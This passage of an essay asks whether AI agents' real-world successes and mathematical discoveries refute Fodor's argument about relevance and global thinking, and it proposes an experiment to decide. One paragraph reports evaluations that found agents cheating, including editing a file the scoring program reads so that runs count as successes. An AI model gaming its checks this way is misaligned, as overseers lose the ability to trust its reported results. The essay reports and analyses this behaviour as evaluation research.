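Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam found a similar gap at OpenAI. For the same models, the time horizon at 80% success that he inferred from METR's trend was 33 times the company's internal figure. His critics point out that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. His comparison also uses an estimate from a general index of ability, not direct measurements by METR.

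The difference between passing a test and doing a job well was already apparent in older models. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long out of date, attempted real changes to existing software, it passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read some of its work and found nothing that the maintainers could have accepted without revision.

Open tasks give the agent less feedback than checkable ones, depend on more background and have vaguer standards of success. If agents often miss relevant facts, we would expect lower scores on open tasks, but a shortage of feedback could produce the same scores even in an agent that missed nothing.

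### Why agents fail

A researcher can test whether a missed fact caused a failure by giving the agent that fact and repeating the task. Nakayashiki's experiment with the withdrawn ban on discounts worked much like this. Making sure the models saw the current record removed about 96% of their errors, so nearly all of those errors came from missing information.

In Ren and Zhang's experiment with simulated apps, by contrast, the agent without memory failed mostly because it ran out of steps, though some of these failures may also have begun with a search in the wrong place. Neither result applies to a week's work, because one experiment centred on a single overlooked record and the other tightly limited the number of steps.

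A classification of failures would also have to include some apparent successes. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These runs should not count as evidence that a model can do the task. But cheating can take considerable skill at finding relevant facts. An agent that notices it can edit a file the scoring program reads has found something that matters to its score and that the designers overlooked.

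Other successes depend on help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. A single intervention can supply a missing fact. If a receptionist at the clinic asks on the third morning what will happen to the reminder letters, the agent will probably handle the rest of the job well, and its record will show a four-day task completed with one interruption.

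### Mathematical discoveries

Fodor believed that everyday thinking resembles science, so an AI that makes discoveries might seem to refute him directly. OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, and its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis followed later that month.

Mathematicians sometimes find what they need in a field with no obvious connection to their problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that the cube of a positive whole number is never the sum of two other such cubes, and that the same is true of every higher power. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s using elliptic curves and modular forms, which nobody thought relevant to the theorem for most of its history. A search that can draw on such distant fields is isotropic. If a model finds a useful theorem in one, it has done something that Fodor thought nobody knew how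 to make a computer do.

A program, by contrast, can check a proof one line at a time without considering anything else that mathematicians believe, because each line has to follow from earlier lines by a rule. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after publication because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The error mattered however well the conclusions fitted with the rest of mathematics.

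Astronomers can't check the solar storm in this way. They accept that it happened because, given everything else they know, it explains the carbon-14 in the cedar rings better than the alternatives do. Fodor called this kind of scientific reasoning Quinean, and a model can prove theorems without it.

A reliable checker also allows a very wasteful search. If only one idea in a thousand leads to a proof, a model that tries 3,000 independent ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and the checker can discard the others. Few people would have the patience to try that many. A model's success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that it finds relevant facts as efficiently as a person does. The method also doesn't help an agent that has one chance to switch off a computer and no checker to consult first.

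Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and which definitions are natural, and those judgements may well depend on how a whole subject fits together. An AI agent's proof of a famous conjecture is no evidence about whether the agent can make such judgements, because people had already chosen the conjecture.

Research on AI is a better test of Fodor's analogy than mathematics, because it is an experimental science. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers have to test such insights by running experiments and deciding which explanation of the results is best, because no proof checker can confirm them. If agents come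 to do this work without much help, mathematics will no longer be the main evidence.

### The case that Fodor was wrong

A critic of Fodor could point to debugging. A programmer sees a few symptoms and has to infer which of countless possible faults best explains them, which is a form of abduction. The fault may be anywhere in the program, in another program or in the machine. Agents now do this for hours at a time in software they did not encounter in training, without being given a list of relevant facts. They run on digital computers, and Fodor thought nobody could say why a digital computer should be able to simulate such thinking.

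This also challenges Fodor's claims about global properties. Suppose that agents choose explanations as well as people do. If choosing that well requires sensitivity to the simplicity of a whole body of beliefs, then computers can have that sensitivity. If it doesn't, people may not need that sensitivity either, and there is much less reason to think that human thought is Quinean.

The agents' remaining failures give Fodor's argument little support, because people also overlook spoons and letters. The failures are also becoming rarer at a rate that does not suggest a fundamental barrier. One Anthropic model's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled from one version to the next.

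### The case that his argument survives

A defender of Fodor can accept all of these results. Fodor argued that classical computation over sentence-like symbols could not explain global thinking, and the successful machines are neural networks. Decades of work on classical programs did not produce an agent that could do a week's work in an unfamiliar office. If Fodor was right about the classical theory, we would expect roughly this pattern, in which machines began to find what matters only after engineers stopped writing down facts and rules for them.

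Fodor also said that nobody understood global thinking, and building a machine that does it doesn't explain how it works. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries without knowing how muscles work. Similarly, engineers have trained models that often pick the right fact, but they can rarely say why a particular model picked it.

Finally, people decide much of what is relevant when they write the training texts, choose the tasks, prepare the files, write the tests and step in when something goes wrong. An agent's success may depend on these judgements as well as its own.

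The first reply saves Fodor's argument against the classical theory, but he would have to give up his claim that neural networks would not help. The second is true today but may not stay true, because researchers can stop a model partway through its reasoning, alter one part of it and run it again, which they can't do with a person. The third is a claim about how much the help matters, which an experiment could test.

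### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could build many copies of the clinic's four-day job that differ only in what depends on the old system. In half of the copies, the old system prints reminder letters, as many real systems do. In the other half, people rely on it in a way that no training text describes. For example, the old computer chimes at closing time, and the pharmacist next door takes the chime as the signal to bring over the evening's prescriptions. One document mentions the chime and another mentions the pharmacist. No test covers either use of the old system, and nobody steps in.

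The researchers would also vary the amount of other material, from perhaps a hundred thousand tokens to ten million, and give the smaller versions to experienced office staff. Whenever an agent failed, they would repeat the run with the fact it had missed placed just before the switch-off. If the agent still went ahead, the problem would be something other than finding the fact.

If agents noticed the pharmacist about as often as the staff did, and adding more material made little difference, it would be hard to argue that their success depends on other people's judgements of relevance. If they reliably noticed the letters but not the pharmacist, while the staff noticed both, the defender's third reply would be largely right. If the staff missed the pharmacist too, people would lack the ability Fodor wanted to explain, at least in this kind of case.

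None of these results would settle whether classical computation could do the same work. To settle that, researchers would have to trace how a successful model got from the switch-off to the pharmacist. If they found rules operating on sentence-like structures at every stage, including the selection of the two facts, Fodor would be wrong about the classical theory. If the selection instead depended on vectors that no one could translate into sentences without losing what made them work, the model's success would support his doubts about the classical theory but refute his doubts about neural networks.
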